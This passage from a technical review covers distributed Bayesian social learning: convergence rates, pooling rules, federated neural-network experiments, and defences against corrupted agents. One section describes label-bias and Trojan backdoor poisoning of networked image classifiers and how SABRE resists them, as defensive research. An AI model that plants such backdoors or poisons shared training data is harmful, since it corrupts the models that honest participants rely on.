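$$r_{i,n} = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\sum_j w_{ij}^{(k)}\, z_{j,n-k},$$

where $w_{ij}^{(k)}$ is an entry of the weight table multiplied by itself $k$ times. It is the weight that agent $i$ gives to an observation that agent $j$ made $k$ rounds ago. For Ana, in the line of three forecasters, the weights are as follows.

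| Age of the reading | Ana's own | Ben's | Chloe's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 rounds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 round | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 rounds | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3 rounds | 0.3125 | 0.5 | 0.1875 |
| Many rounds | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Ana counts a new reading of her own in full, but its weight then falls towards 0.25. Chloe's readings take two rounds to reach her, and their weight rises towards the same value. The bottom row, which contains the eigenvector centralities $v_j$, is the same for Ben and Chloe because the weight of a sufficiently old reading depends only on who made it.

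In the long run, every agent's log ratio therefore grows by an average of $\sum_j v_j I_j(\theta^*,\theta)$ per round, where

$$I_j(\theta^*,\theta) = D\big(f_j\|\ell_j(\cdot|\theta)\big) - D\big(f_j\|\ell_j(\cdot|\theta^*)\big)$$

measures how much worse $\theta$ fits agent $j$'s data than $\theta^*$ does. If a storm is coming, $I_j$ is 0.53 for a forecaster with a barometer and zero for one without any instruments. If Ben has the only barometer, the network gains 0.27 per round, and everyone's belief in calm weather falls to one in a thousand after about 26 rounds. If Chloe has it instead, this takes about 52 rounds, because she has half of Ben's influence. With a barometer each, they need about 13 rounds, which is no faster than one forecaster working alone, although a single learner with all three readings would be faster.

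### The convergence theorem

Lalitha and colleagues turn this average into a guarantee for a finite number of rounds. Let $\Theta$ be the list of hypotheses and $\Theta^*$ the set of those that are best for every agent. The guaranteed rate depends on the false hypothesis that the network finds hardest to rule out:

$$K = \min_{\theta^*\in\Theta^*,\;\theta\notin\Theta^*} \sum_j v_j\, I_j(\theta^*,\theta).$$

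For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\max_i \max_{\theta\notin\Theta^*} q_{i,n}(\theta) < e^{-n(K-\varepsilon)} \quad\text{if}\quad n \ge \frac{8\,C^2 \log(N|\Theta|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,(1-\lambda_2)}.$$

$q_{i,n}$ is the belief agent $i$ holds just after its local update in round $n$, $N$ is the number of agents, and $|\Theta|$ is the number of hypotheses. $C$ is the log of the ratio of the largest possible likelihood value to the smallest, so no observation can move a log ratio by more than $C$. The published statement has $C$ in place of $C^2$, but the proof relies on McDiarmid's inequality, which gives $C^2$.

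The remaining quantity, $\lambda_2$, is the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight table in absolute value (the largest is always 1). It determines how quickly the rows of the repeated table approach the centralities. For the three forecasters $\lambda_2 = 0.5$, so the gaps in the table above halve each round. The difference $1-\lambda_2$ is the spectral gap, and a large one means news spreads quickly.

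The gap does not appear in $K$ because it affects only a bounded error. In their proof, Lalitha and colleagues split each agent's log ratio into the centrality-weighted evidence and this error, which arises because recent readings have not yet reached their final weights. The error never exceeds $4C\log N/(1-\lambda_2)$. A poorly connected network therefore starts late but then learns at the same rate as a well-connected one with the same centralities. For the three forecasters, the error is at most about 12, which equals the evidence they collect in 23 rounds if each has a barometer.

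Giving agents equal influence can shrink the gap. If Ana and Ben give each other a weight of 1/6, and Ben and Chloe do the same, all three centralities are equal, but $\lambda_2$ rises to 5/6, which triples the limit on the error. Nedić and colleagues note in their 2017 paper that under this scheme the gap can shrink in proportion to $1/N^2$ as the network grows. Their tutorial describes a faster version in which agents also use the beliefs from the round before, so the delay grows roughly in proportion to $N$ instead of $N^2$. This version requires that the network stay fixed and that every agent know roughly how many agents there are.

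The sample bound is very cautious. For the three forecasters with barometers, $C = \log 4$. To guarantee with 95% probability that beliefs fall at half the rate $K$ or faster, the formula requires about 2,060 rounds, by which time the guarantee puts belief in calm weather below $e^{-550}$. The bound is more useful for seeing how the time needed grows with the size and shape of the network than for deciding when to stop.

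### What each assumption does

Lalitha and colleagues assume that the network is strongly connected. That assumption fails if Ana gives half her weight to a newspaper columnist who has no evidence, never listens to her and always considers a storm an even chance. Each of Ana's readings then counts in full at first, by half at the next step and by a quarter at the one after, so all her readings together never count for more than two. Her log ratio hovers around 2 × 0.53 ≈ 1.07, a belief of about 0.74, and she never becomes sure. Matta and colleagues analyse such networks by dividing them into groups that only send and groups that receive. They show that in the long run only the senders' evidence has any weight, and that the links leading to a receiver determine each sender's share. Receivers who listen to different senders can end up certain of different things.

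The theorem also requires the network to be aperiodic, which excludes, for example, two agents who each give all their weight to the other. Their weights would alternate forever instead of settling. Matta and colleagues show that beliefs converge even without this condition, because the weights still have the right average over time.

A further assumption is that one hypothesis fits every agent's data at least as well as any other. No $I_j$ is then negative, so on average no agent's evidence moves the network away from the answer. For each false hypothesis, at least one agent has a positive $I_j$, so $K$ is positive because every agent in a strongly connected network has some influence. In the ring of seven agents, each agent can rule out one false hypothesis. If all seven had equal influence, the group would rule out each false hypothesis at a seventh of the rate that the informed agent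 could alone.

Priors must give every hypothesis a positive probability, since geometric pooling would spread one agent's zero to the whole network. Likelihoods must stay between two positive limits, because otherwise a single freak observation could outweigh any amount of earlier evidence. Gaussian noise violates this second condition, yet the agents in Lalitha and colleagues' regression experiment still learned the right answer. Matta and colleagues require only finite divergences, but their theorem does not give the number of rounds needed to learn.

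The most important restriction is that $\Theta$ must be finite and $\mathcal{Q}$ must contain every distribution over it, because this excludes agents who approximate their posteriors. Each projection they make would add an error to the log ratios. These errors might cancel or accumulate, and the theorem does not bound them. A neural network with Gaussian beliefs about its weights is outside the theorem's scope because its parameters are continuous and its beliefs are approximate.

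### Continuous parameters

With a continuous parameter, there is no second-best hypothesis at a fixed distance from the best, and parameters very close to $\theta^*$ are almost impossible to rule out. Nedić and colleagues therefore ask how much belief lies within a ball around $\theta^*$. They measure its radius $r$ by the Hellinger distance, whose square is half the total squared difference between the square roots of two densities, and average the squares over the agents. For parameters in a closed and bounded region, they prove that, with high probability and after enough rounds, every agent satisfies

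$$q_{i,n+1}(\text{ball}) \ge 1 - \chi\, e^{-n r^2/16},$$

where $\chi$ does not depend on $n$. The proof cuts the region outside the ball into rings and covers each ring with a finite number of small balls, which it can treat much like a finite list of hypotheses. It assumes equal influence, a common prior with enough probability near $\theta^*$, and exact Bayesian updates, so it does not cover projection either.

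The guarantee weakens as the ball shrinks. For coin tosses with $\theta^* = 0.5$, the interval from 0.45 to 0.55 has $r^2 \approx 0.00125$, and the exponent grows by 1 only about every 12,800 rounds. Actual learning is much faster. In the ring of four agents with different coins, about 95% of each agent's belief lies in that interval after about 400 rounds. Nedić and colleagues use this ring to illustrate their theorem, although the proof assumes that $\theta^*$ matches every agent's data exactly and 0.5 doesn't match any agent's data.

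### Agents whose evidence conflicts

Alone, the four agents with different coins would become sure of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but together they approach 0.5. They take time to agree because each agent's own latest tosses have extra weight. If all start with a uniform belief, the first agent's mean estimate is 0.44 on average after ten rounds and the fourth agent's is 0.56. After a hundred rounds, the averages are 0.493 and 0.507. The first agent's count of ones stays about 0.75 below half the number of rounds, and this shortfall matters less as the counts grow.

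With other weights, the running counts lead every agent to the centrality-weighted average

$$\theta = \sum_j v_j\, p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the frequency of ones in agent $j$'s data. This is also the value that minimises the weighted misfit $\sum_j v_j D(f_j\|\ell_j(\cdot|\theta))$. Suppose the fourth agent becomes more stubborn and gives each neighbour 1/18 instead of 1/6, keeping 8/9 for itself. The others change nothing. The centralities become 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, and the whole ring settles on 0.6. The fourth agent has gained influence merely by listening less. If it stopped listening altogether, everyone would end at 0.8.

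(In this example, Nedić and colleagues print the divergence with its arguments reversed. The minimum is at 0.5 either way when influence is equal, but with the unequal centralities above the reversed version would give 0.61.)

Matta and colleagues prove that, for a finite list of hypotheses, all agents in a connected network become certain of the one with the lowest weighted misfit, provided no other hypothesis ties with it. Their proof drops the assumption that one hypothesis suits every agent. In one of their examples, twelve agents receive Gaussian data with variance 1. The mean is 0.8 for four agents, 1.6 for another four and 2.4 for the rest. The hypotheses are means of 1, 2 and 3, and their weighted misfits are 0.414, 0.314 and 1.214. All twelve agents therefore settle on 2, including the four who would have chosen 1 alone. The difference in misfit between 2 and 1 is only 0.1 per round.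 In a similar network where everyone's data have a mean of 1, the difference between the true hypothesis and its nearest rival is 0.5 per round, and the agents learn the true one about five times as fast.

Certainty is therefore poor evidence that a hypothesis fits the data. If agents with data centred on 1 and agents with data centred on 3 each had half the influence, the network would become certain of 2, which is wrong for everyone. An agent could detect the misfit by comparing its own observations with the group's conclusion, but not from the beliefs it exchanges with other agents.

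### When the truth changes

All these results assume that the truth stays the same. If it changes, the evidence collected earlier slows the agents' adjustment. Suppose all three forecasters have barometers and conditions favour a storm for 100 rounds. Their log odds on a storm reach about 53. If the weather then turns calm, the log odds fall by 0.58 per round on average, so the forecasters still consider a storm more likely than not for about 92 rounds. The longer conditions favoured a storm, the longer this delay lasts. *Doubly Adaptive Social Learning* calls such agents "stubborn".

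Adaptive social learning lets agents control the relative importance of old and new data. A simple version raises the pooled belief to the power $1-d$ before applying Bayes' rule, where $d$ is a small discount:

$$r_{i,t} = z_{i,t} + (1-d)\sum_j w_{ij}\, r_{j,t-1}.$$

This rule also minimises the combined objective if we add an imaginary neighbour who always considers every hypothesis equally likely. The agent gives this neighbour a weight of $d$ and scales down its other weights to keep the total the same. Like the columnist, the extra neighbour stops the log ratio from growing forever. For the forecasters, the log ratio levels off at about $0.53/d$ on average.

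The discount makes agents quicker to react but more likely to be wrong when nothing has changed. The table shows the average delay after the weather changes and the approximate share of rounds in a long storm in which a forecaster working alone would favour the wrong hypothesis.

| Discount $d$ | Rounds until calm looks more likely | Wrong during a long storm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | Eventually never |
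| 0.01 | 46 | Almost never |
| 0.1 | 7 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 10% |

Pooling reduces these errors by averaging the noise in the three barometers, but it does not shorten the average delay. The best discount depends on how often the truth changes, which the agents may not know.

*Doubly Adaptive Social Learning* also drops the assumption that agents know their likelihoods. The agents instead estimate these from labelled examples by stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size, so their models can keep changing too. The probability of a wrong decision falls exponentially, then levels off at a value of the order of the discount and the step size. Smaller values of these lower the final error but slow the adjustment. The method can run indefinitely without a restart, and it has also been tested on a stream of real images.

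### Changing networks and changing rules

In their tutorial, Nedić and colleagues also let the network change from round to round, as long as the connections made within every block of $B$ rounds link all the agents. If influence is equal in every round, beliefs in the wrong hypotheses still fall exponentially after a delay. The network affects the length of the delay but not the guaranteed rate. When connections run only one way, agents can pass on an additional number that corrects for unequal influence. The guarantee is then very weak in the worst case, with a delay that can grow roughly like $N^{2NB}$.

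The October 2026 theorem of Oukaci and colleagues, which lets agents on a fixed network pool in different and changing ways, covers the family of power means,

$$g_i(\theta) \propto \Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\, q_j(\theta)^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho},$$

with $\rho$ between −1 and 1. Arithmetic pooling has $\rho = 1$, geometric pooling is the limit as $\rho$ approaches 0, and $\rho = -1$ gives harmonic pooling. For Ana at 0.5 and Ben at 0.9 with equal weights, the three rules give 0.70, 0.75 and 0.79. A negative $\rho$ gives more influence to whichever neighbour doubts a hypothesis most, and a positive $\rho$ to whichever finds it most credible. Agents may also pay less attention to others as time passes, but their attention must fade more slowly than $1/t$, since an agent that stops listening too early may never receive what the others know.

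Every agent still learns the truth with probability one, but the speed depends heavily on the rule. If attention to others fades to zero and every agent's $\rho$ stays below some fixed negative number, all of them rule out a false hypothesis at least as fast as the best-informed agent could alone. If every $\rho$ stays above some fixed positive number, no agent rules it out faster than the worst-informed agent could alone. In that case, a single agent who can't distinguish the false hypothesis from the truth slows everyone to less than an exponential rate. Geometric pooling gives a rate between these two, equal to the weighted average of the agents' individual rates.

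The guarantee for harmonic pooling depends on the fading attention. With steady attention, it falls by at least $|\log w_{ii}|/|\rho|$, where $w_{ii}$ is the smallest weight any agent gives itself. The forecasters keep half their weight for themselves, so they would lose at least 0.69. That is more than the 0.53 their barometers provide, so nothing would be guaranteed. Oukaci and colleagues also prove that, under every rule they consider, no agent can learn faster than an imaginary one who receives, in every round, the most informative observation made anywhere in the network. For three barometers, this upper limit is 0.96 per round.

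In a simulation that illustrates the results, a committee of two engineers, two economists and two managers assesses a project. The engineers' evidence can reveal technical faults but not excessive costs, the economists' evidence does the opposite, and the managers have weak evidence on both. For a technical fault, the divergences are 0.339 for the engineers, 0 for the economists and 0.020 for the managers. The average is 0.12, and the engineers, who are the best informed, have almost three times that. Over 300 runs, the committee's doubts fell faster if everyone switched to harmonic pooling at a meeting in round 10, even though the meeting provided no new evidence. Without a meeting, a committee that mixed harmonic, geometric and arithmetic pooling also did better than one that used only geometric pooling.

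But beliefs can converge faster without decisions improving. If all agents start undecided and square every likelihood, their log ratios and the rate $K$ double, yet each agent still ranks the hypotheses in the same order in every round. *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning* (2026) therefore studies the probability that an agent's most believed hypothesis is wrong. An exponential rate also describes beliefs only after some time, which varies between runs. In the paper's simulations, a modified rule that uses quantised values (rounded to a limited set) often made mistakes when the optimal decision rule did not, sometimes with a belief in the truth close to zero.

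Harmonic pooling raises the same concern. In early rounds, the agent who most doubts a hypothesis may have had misleading readings, and that hypothesis may be the true one. Oukaci and colleagues report the committee's average belief in the truth and its remaining doubt, but not how often its members would have made the wrong decision. They also assume that every agent considers the true hypothesis and has correct likelihoods, and they leave open whether the results hold without these assumptions. Harmonic pooling is therefore still unproven for agents with conflicting evidence, like the four with different coins.

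## Approximate beliefs in practice: networks of learning machines

The convergence theorems do not cover agents that train neural networks, because these agents can only approximate their posteriors. Researchers have learned about networks of such agents mostly from simulations and from studying particular ways that merging fails.

### Beliefs that do not line up

Suppose Ana and Ben both assume that winter nights come in two kinds, and each wants to learn the typical temperature of each kind, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The numbering of the kinds is arbitrary, so if the data point to 0 °C and 10 °C, the exact posterior has two equal peaks, at (0, 10) and (10, 0). A Gaussian has only one peak, so an agent that minimises free energy over independent Gaussians ends up at one of the two, depending on where its search began. This doesn't matter for a lone agent, because both peaks describe the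 same nights. But if Ana ends up at (0, 10) and Ben at (10, 0), with the same precision, their geometric pool is centred on (5, 5), which neither of them finds credible. Pooling their exact posteriors would have kept both peaks.

Campbell and How (2014), in *Approximate Decentralized Bayesian Inference*, found this problem in a wide class of models whose parameters can be swapped without changing the predictions. Their agents merge beliefs by multiplicative pooling. The merged belief was exactly the centralised posterior when ten agents estimated a single unknown mean. But when the ten agents shared 30 observations from a mixture of three Gaussians, the exact posterior had six peaks, one for each ordering of the components, and the merged belief looked nothing like it.

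Their repair adds an optimisation step before merging:

1. Replace each agent's belief with the sum of all its reorderings, which restores the missing peaks.
2. Multiply these sums together. The result has one term for every combination of orderings, or about 60 million terms for ten agents and three components.
3. Keep only the term with the largest total weight, which is the one in which the agents' beliefs overlap most.

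If Ana's and Ben's beliefs have standard deviations of 2 °C and the prior is nearly flat, the term with Ben's two temperatures swapped has about 270,000 times the weight of the term without the swap. This weight corresponds to $Z_i$ in geometric pooling, so by choosing the term with the most weight, the agents choose the ordering in which they disagree least. With 60 million terms, and more as models grow, checking every one is impractical, so Campbell and How try swaps and keep those that help, which may miss the best ordering.

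They also tested the method on a model that sorts the words of 18,689 newsgroup posts into 20 topics, whose numbering is arbitrary. With 5, 10 or 50 agents, the aligned and merged belief predicted missing words better than the individual agents' beliefs did. It also beat an earlier method that merges without aligning. On photographs of faces, alignment helped only slightly, since many different sets of features describe a face about equally well. Reordering also cannot help agents that have learned different topics.

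### What averaging network weights assumes

The units in a neural network's hidden layer are interchangeable too. Swapping two of them, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged, so a layer of 200 units has $200!$ equivalent orderings. If Ana's first unit responds to loops in a handwritten digit and her second to straight strokes, while Ben's do the reverse, averaging their weights produces two units that respond weakly to both.

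Lalitha and colleagues trained networks with two such layers and about 199,000 parameters. A Gaussian belief that included all the correlations between parameters would need about 20 billion numbers, so they used independent Gaussians, with one mean and one variance per parameter. The agents then pool their beliefs by taking a precision-weighted average for each parameter separately. This makes sense only if each parameter has the same function in every agent's network and the omitted correlations would have changed the result little.

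Lalitha and colleagues start every agent from the same random values to keep the networks aligned. In ordinary federated learning, a central server averages the agents' parameters in every round and sends the average back, so the agents regularly return to a common starting point. Lalitha and colleagues' agents share a starting point only once, and after that only the pooled priors keep their networks aligned.

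### The 2019 experiments

The simplest test repeated the two-agent regression with four agents and had the same outcome. Gaussian beliefs are exact in this model, so the result supports the pooling step but does not test approximation.

The other tests used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), each with 60,000 small training images. The benchmark was federated averaging, the server-based method.

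| Network | Images | Average accuracy | Server-based averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, 9 agents | Digits | 97.55% | 98% |
| Star, 9 agents | Clothing | 84.21% | 87.33% |
| Star, 9 agents, similar garments separated | Clothing | 69.7% | – |
| Changing star, 25 agents | Digits | 96.5% | – |
| Changing star, 100 agents | Digits | 92.3% | – |

In the first two rows, the agents without a server made nearly a quarter more errors than the server-based method. The images and networks were small even by 2019 standards, so the figures are mainly useful as tests of the theory.

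The theory predicts faster learning when the best-informed agents have the most influence. In the star network, one central agent exchanges beliefs with eight edge agents. For the digits, the centre held every image of 2 to 9, and the edge agents shared the zeros and ones. The centre weighted all nine agents equally, while each edge agent gave the centre a weight of $a$ and kept the rest for itself. The centre's eigenvector centrality is $9a/(9a+8)$, which rises from 0.10 to 0.44 as $a$ goes from 0.1 to 0.7. Both accuracy and speed improved as $a$ increased, as predicted. But raising $a$ from 0.1 to 0.5 also widens the spectral gap from 0.1 to 0.5, so information spreads faster. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the centre's greater influence.

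A second experiment comes closer to doing so. Lalitha and colleagues arranged nine agents in a three-by-three grid with fixed weights and changed only the position of the agent that held the digits 2 to 9. The middle position has a centrality of 5/33 and a corner has 3/33. The network learned faster when that agent was in the middle. Distance may explain some of the advantage, because information needs four steps to get from one corner to the opposite corner but at most two to get from the middle to any agent.

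The fall from 96.5% to 92.3% is harder to interpret. (The paper's supplement gives 95.6% for the smaller network.) In these tests the central agent was connected to only a few others at a time, 5 of 25 or 10 of 100, while the rest waited. Lalitha and colleagues attribute the fall to the lack of regular synchronisation across the network. But the larger network also divided the same images among more agents, so each had 594 instead of 2,307, and each took part in half as many rounds. The experiment does not show how much of the fall was due to network size.

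The worst result came from splitting similar classes between agents. Accuracy reached 84.21% when the centre held all the shirt-like garments, but fell to 69.7% when the edge agents received the pullovers and the centre kept the coats and shirts. Similarly, when no agent had both fours and nines, agents remained unsure about whichever of the two digits they had never seen. Lalitha and colleagues point out that no agent had both classes to compare, and they connect these failures with their theorem's requirement that, for every wrong hypothesis, some agent can rule it out.

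That seems to read too much into the requirement. A network that labels coats as pullovers fits the centre's data badly, and one that labels pullovers as coats fits the edge agents' data badly, so some agent can rule out each error. Exact beliefs would combine the two constraints, just as a central learner does. The approximation is a more likely cause. An agent trained without pullovers can fit its data without learning features that distinguish them from coats. Many other settings of its weights would fit equally well, but a single narrow peak cannot represent them, so the agent cannot pass them on to its neighbours.

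### Counting each dataset once

Each edge agent in the digit experiment went through its 1,583 images five times per round for 800 rounds. The learning rule treats every batch as new evidence, so each agent double-counted its own images. The predictions were still good, but the variances of beliefs formed this way do not measure how much the agents know.

Gong, Simeone and Kang (2021), in *Bayesian Variational Federated Learning and Unlearning in Decentralized Networks*, avoid this by having each agent keep a record of its own contribution. There is one shared belief, which passes from agent to agent along a random path. It is the product of the prior and one factor $t_k$ for each agent. When the belief reaches agent $k$, the agent divides out its old factor and minimises

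$$\mathbb{E}_q[\text{loss}_k(\theta)] + D\big(q\,\|\,q_{\text{old}}/t_k\big).$$

The agent then stores its new factor and passes the belief on. Suppose an agent has 30 ones and 70 zeros from tossing a coin. On its first visit, it adds these counts to the shared beta distribution. On the next visit, it subtracts them before adding them again, which leaves the shared belief unchanged. If each agent's update is exact, the shared belief equals the centralised posterior once every agent has had a turn. With ten agents who can all reach one another, this takes about 25 steps on average.

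The same record lets an agent withdraw its data, which Gong and colleagues relate to the legal "right to be forgotten". The agent subtracts its factor without replacing it. With ten agents, the belief takes about 9 steps to reach the departing agent, whereas retraining the other nine from scratch takes about 22. Geometric pooling has no such shortcut, because an agent's old evidence is spread across everyone's beliefs with weights that depend on its age.

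If the updates are approximate, subtraction removes the departing agent's influence less completely, because the other agents fitted their factors while its data still influenced the shared belief. In Gong and colleagues' test of such a case, subtraction still gave a result close to that of retraining. However, their models had only one parameter, and the agents work one at a time, which would be slow in a large network. *Forget-SVGD* (2021) represents beliefs by collections of parameter values instead of formulas, but it needs a central server.

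In *Decentralized Machine Learning with Centralized Performance Guarantees via Gibbs Algorithms*, Bermudez, Perlaza and Esnaola (2026) let each agent in a chain use the previous agent's exact belief as its prior. They prove that after one pass the last agent has exactly the belief of a central learner, provided that agents with more data penalise departures from the prior less, so that every example counts equally. Bayes' rule already has this property, and the theorem extends it to other loss functions. They leave open what happens when messages arrive distorted, which would include approximate beliefs. They also note that sending an exact belief can take as much communication as sending the data.

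A chain does not suit robots that all receive new data at once. For such cases, Paritosh, Atanasov and Martínez (2023), in *Distributed Variational Inference for Online Supervised Learning*, start from the free energy of a central learner whose prior is the geometric average of all $N$ agents' beliefs. They split it into one part for each agent, which in the notation used here is

$$-\mathbb{E}_q[\log \ell_i(x_i|\theta)] + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j w_{ij}\,D(q\|q_j).$$

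The sum of these parts is an upper bound on the surprise of all the agents' observations. The bound is looser the more the agents disagree, and looser still if $\mathcal{Q}$ does not contain the exact posterior.

The only difference from the combined objective is the factor $1/N$. Multiplying by $N$ shows that this factor makes each agent raise its likelihood to the power $N$. In a network where everyone has equal influence, pooling eventually divides each observation's weight by $N$, so each counts exactly once, as it would for a central learner. Until then, agents overweight their own latest readings. For example, if three forecasters all start undecided, a single falling barometer reading would raise Ana's belief to 0.95, although the reading justifies only 0.73. Paritosh and colleagues derive explicit updates for Gaussian beliefs that need no random sampling, and apply a version with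 independent parameters to indoor mapping by several robots with laser scanners.

### Corrupted neighbours

The work so far assumes that all agents are honest. *SABRE* (Heydaribeni, Javidi and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with the 2019 experiments, shows that the original rule fails without this assumption. In linear regression, if an attacker adds the same bias to some agents' labels, every agent in the network converges to a wrong answer, including those whose data are clean.

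Their remedy, SABRE, gives each agent a local belief, trained only on the agent's own data, and a social belief, trained on that data and neighbours' messages. The local belief is less accurate, but no neighbour can corrupt it. The agent accepts a neighbour's message only if, for every parameter, the neighbour's mean lies within $\kappa$ standard deviations of its own local mean. It weights the accepted messages equally and ignores the others. If its social belief drifts outside the same range, it resets the affected parameters to their local values.

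Suppose Ana estimates from her own data that the temperature at the buoy is 4 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. With $\kappa = 2$, she listens to neighbours whose estimates are between 2 and 6 °C. If her standard deviation were 10 °C, she would accept estimates between −16 and 24 °C. So she can reject her neighbours' estimates on questions she has studied herself while staying open to them on questions she knows little about.

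For linear regression, Heydaribeni and colleagues prove that the honest agents learn the truth if their data together are sufficient, they stay connected with one another over time, and each has data on at least one parameter in common with every corrupted neighbour. Honest agents need not be in the majority, whereas methods that rely on a median or a trimmed average require an honest majority because they identify bad messages by comparing them with the rest.

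They then simulated 50 agents, each with about 100 digits written by one person, and corrupted ten of them in five ways. SABRE's accuracy stayed around 95% under all five attacks, while each of the other defences failed against at least one. A Trojan attack was the hardest to detect. In this attack, some training images carry a small added pattern and a false label, so the network behaves normally until the pattern appears in an input. The pattern still worked about 30% of the time against SABRE, compared with about 95% against trimmed averaging. When false labels corrupted 40 of the 50 agents, SABRE's accuracy fell only slightly.

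The proofs do not cover neural networks, and the test that messages must pass looks too strict for them. Even if a neighbour were exactly right and Ana's variances were accurate, the neighbour's mean for each parameter would be more than two standard deviations from Ana's about 5% of the time. It would pass 100 independent checks less than 1% of the time, and these networks have far more than 100 parameters. SABRE's success therefore suggests that honest networks stay much closer together than their stated uncertainty implies. The five attacks were also existing ones, not designed to defeat SABRE. An attacker who could estimate a victim's local belief might shift it gradually while staying within the accepted range.

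Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure and Private Distributed Bayesian Federated Learning Design*, keep geometric pooling and the Gaussian free-energy update, but each device uses reinforcement learning to choose which neighbours to learn from. A device estimates a neighbour's prior from the previous round's messages. If the neighbour's new belief is too far from this estimate, the device gives that belief less weight. The same estimate creates a privacy risk, because a neighbour that has a device's prior and two of its successive beliefs can reconstruct private images. The devices therefore keep changing partners so that no neighbour sees enough to do this. The two aims conflict, because hiding a device's prior from its neighbours also makes a fake belief harder for them to recognise.

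In a simulation with six devices, one of which sent random beliefs, this method was up to 30% more accurate on digits than averaging over random connections. It did about as well as a method that requires cryptographic proofs, but each operation took 30 milliseconds, while generating a proof took seven seconds.

### How close agents now come to a central learner

For models that are linear in their parameters, networks of agents now nearly match a central learner. *Decentralized Online Ensembles of Gaussian Processes for Multi-Agent Systems* (Llorente, Waxman and Djurić, 2025) starts with Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions and require a lot of computation. It approximates the function by a weighted sum of 100 random waves, and the agents learn the weights by exact Bayesian inference. All the agents generate the same waves from a shared random seed, so each weight applies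 to the same wave for every agent. This avoids the alignment problem that Campbell and How had to repair.

In each time step, the agents average the statistics of their new data with their neighbours ten times, then multiply the result by the number of agents to approximate the sum that a central learner would use. On three real datasets, five agents predicted about as well as a single agent running the same method, and were competitive with a centrally trained Gaussian process. But the method requires ten exchanges for every batch of data, and each message includes a full 100-by-100 matrix. Sending a full matrix would be impractical for a neural network with 199,000 parameters.

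Other methods draw samples from the posterior instead of using a family $\mathcal{Q}$. Each agent repeatedly adjusts one set of parameter values to fit the data, with random noise added so that the values it passes through over time are these samples. *Decentralized Proximal Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2026) and *DIGing-SGLD* (2025) both take this approach. *DIGing-SGLD* reports that the network itself biases the samples in many earlier versions, even if agents use all their data at every step. It corrects for this by having agents track the gradient for the whole network, including when connections change. Its tests are on linear and logistic regression.

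For neural networks, the recent figures are harder to compare with those from 2019. Yang and colleagues also test their method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Given the same time, it is up to 5% more accurate than one encrypted method and up to 20% more accurate than another. Because these comparisons are with other defences rather than a network trained on all the data, they do not show how much accuracy the devices lose by keeping their data apart. *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) has both a central learner and centres that train alone among its baselines, but it applies Bayes' rule to each centre's estimate of how useful its partners are and leaves the network weights as ordinary numbers.

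## How the rule compares with fully Bayesian social learning

Every agent described so far takes its neighbours' beliefs at face value and merges them. A fully Bayesian agent treats an announcement as evidence and works out how probable it was under each hypothesis. Suppose everyone knows that Ana and Ben both start at 0.5 and that Ben has a barometer like hers. If he announces 0.73, his barometer must have shown falling pressure, which happens with probability 0.8 before a storm and 0.3 otherwise. Ana can therefore multiply her odds by 0.8/0.3, as if she had read his barometer herself.

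This is easy because Ben has only one source of information. If he had already talked to Chloe, several combinations of readings could produce the same number. Ana would have to work out which combinations were possible, and whether she had also received any of Chloe's evidence by another route.

### Four agents and one shared observation

Matta and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a network of four agents. Agent 1 makes an observation, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and sends the result to agents 2 and 3. Each of them adds its own observation and sends its updated belief to agent 4, which has also made an observation but receives nothing directly from agent 1.

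Suppose everyone starts at even odds and every observation favours a storm by 2 to 1. Agents 2 and 3 then both report odds of 4 to 1. The table shows three ways for agent 4 to combine these reports with its own evidence. The last three columns give the exponent on each observation's likelihood in the result.

| Method | Odds on a storm | Probability | Observation 1 | Observations 2 and 3, each | Observation 4 |
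|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian answer | 16 | 0.94 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply the odds | 32 | 0.97 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric pool, equal weights | 3.2 | 0.76 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Multiplying gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32, which counts observation 1 twice because both reports contain it. Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017) distinguish two kinds of double counting, named by economists and engineers, in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard*. "Redundancy neglect" means overlooking that several neighbours may have the same source, and "data incest" means overlooking that a neighbour's view may partly derive from one's own.

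Geometric pooling does not detect the overlap either, so observation 1 still counts twice as much as any other. The pool avoids inflated confidence only because its weights sum to 1, so the merged log odds can't exceed the highest log odds among the beliefs it merges. Over many rounds of the combined update, the weight $w_{ij}^{(k)}$ of any single observation likewise stays between 0 and 1, though most observations get much less than full weight. Pooling first and then updating helps a little, since agent 4 then counts its own observation in full and reaches odds of about 5.

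That caution is exactly right when the reports rest on the same evidence. If agents 2 and 3 had made no observations and only passed on what agent 1 told them, both would report odds of 2. Multiplying the two reports would give 4, while pooling them with equal weights would give the correct 2. Most networks fall between this case, where all the evidence is shared, and the case that suits multiplication, where none of it is.

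Shrinking every weight also leaves the relative weights of the observations wrong, which can reverse a conclusion. Suppose observation 1 favours a storm by 3 to 1, observations 2 and 3 each favour calm by 2 to 1, and agent 4 has seen nothing. All the evidence together gives odds of 3/4 on a storm, so calm is more likely. But agents 2 and 3 each combine observation 1 with their own observation and report odds of 1.5 on a storm. Multiplying gives 2.25 and pooling gives 1.3, so agent 4 would expect a storm under either rule.

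A fully Bayesian agent 4 avoids this by inferring the observations behind each report. If it knows that observation 1 either multiplies or divides the odds of a storm by 3, and that observation 2 does the same by 2, it can work out that agent 2 can only report odds of 6, 1.5, 0.67 or 0.17. A report of 1.5 means that observation 1 favoured a storm and observation 2 did not. Agent 4 can do the same with agent 3's report and then count each observation once.

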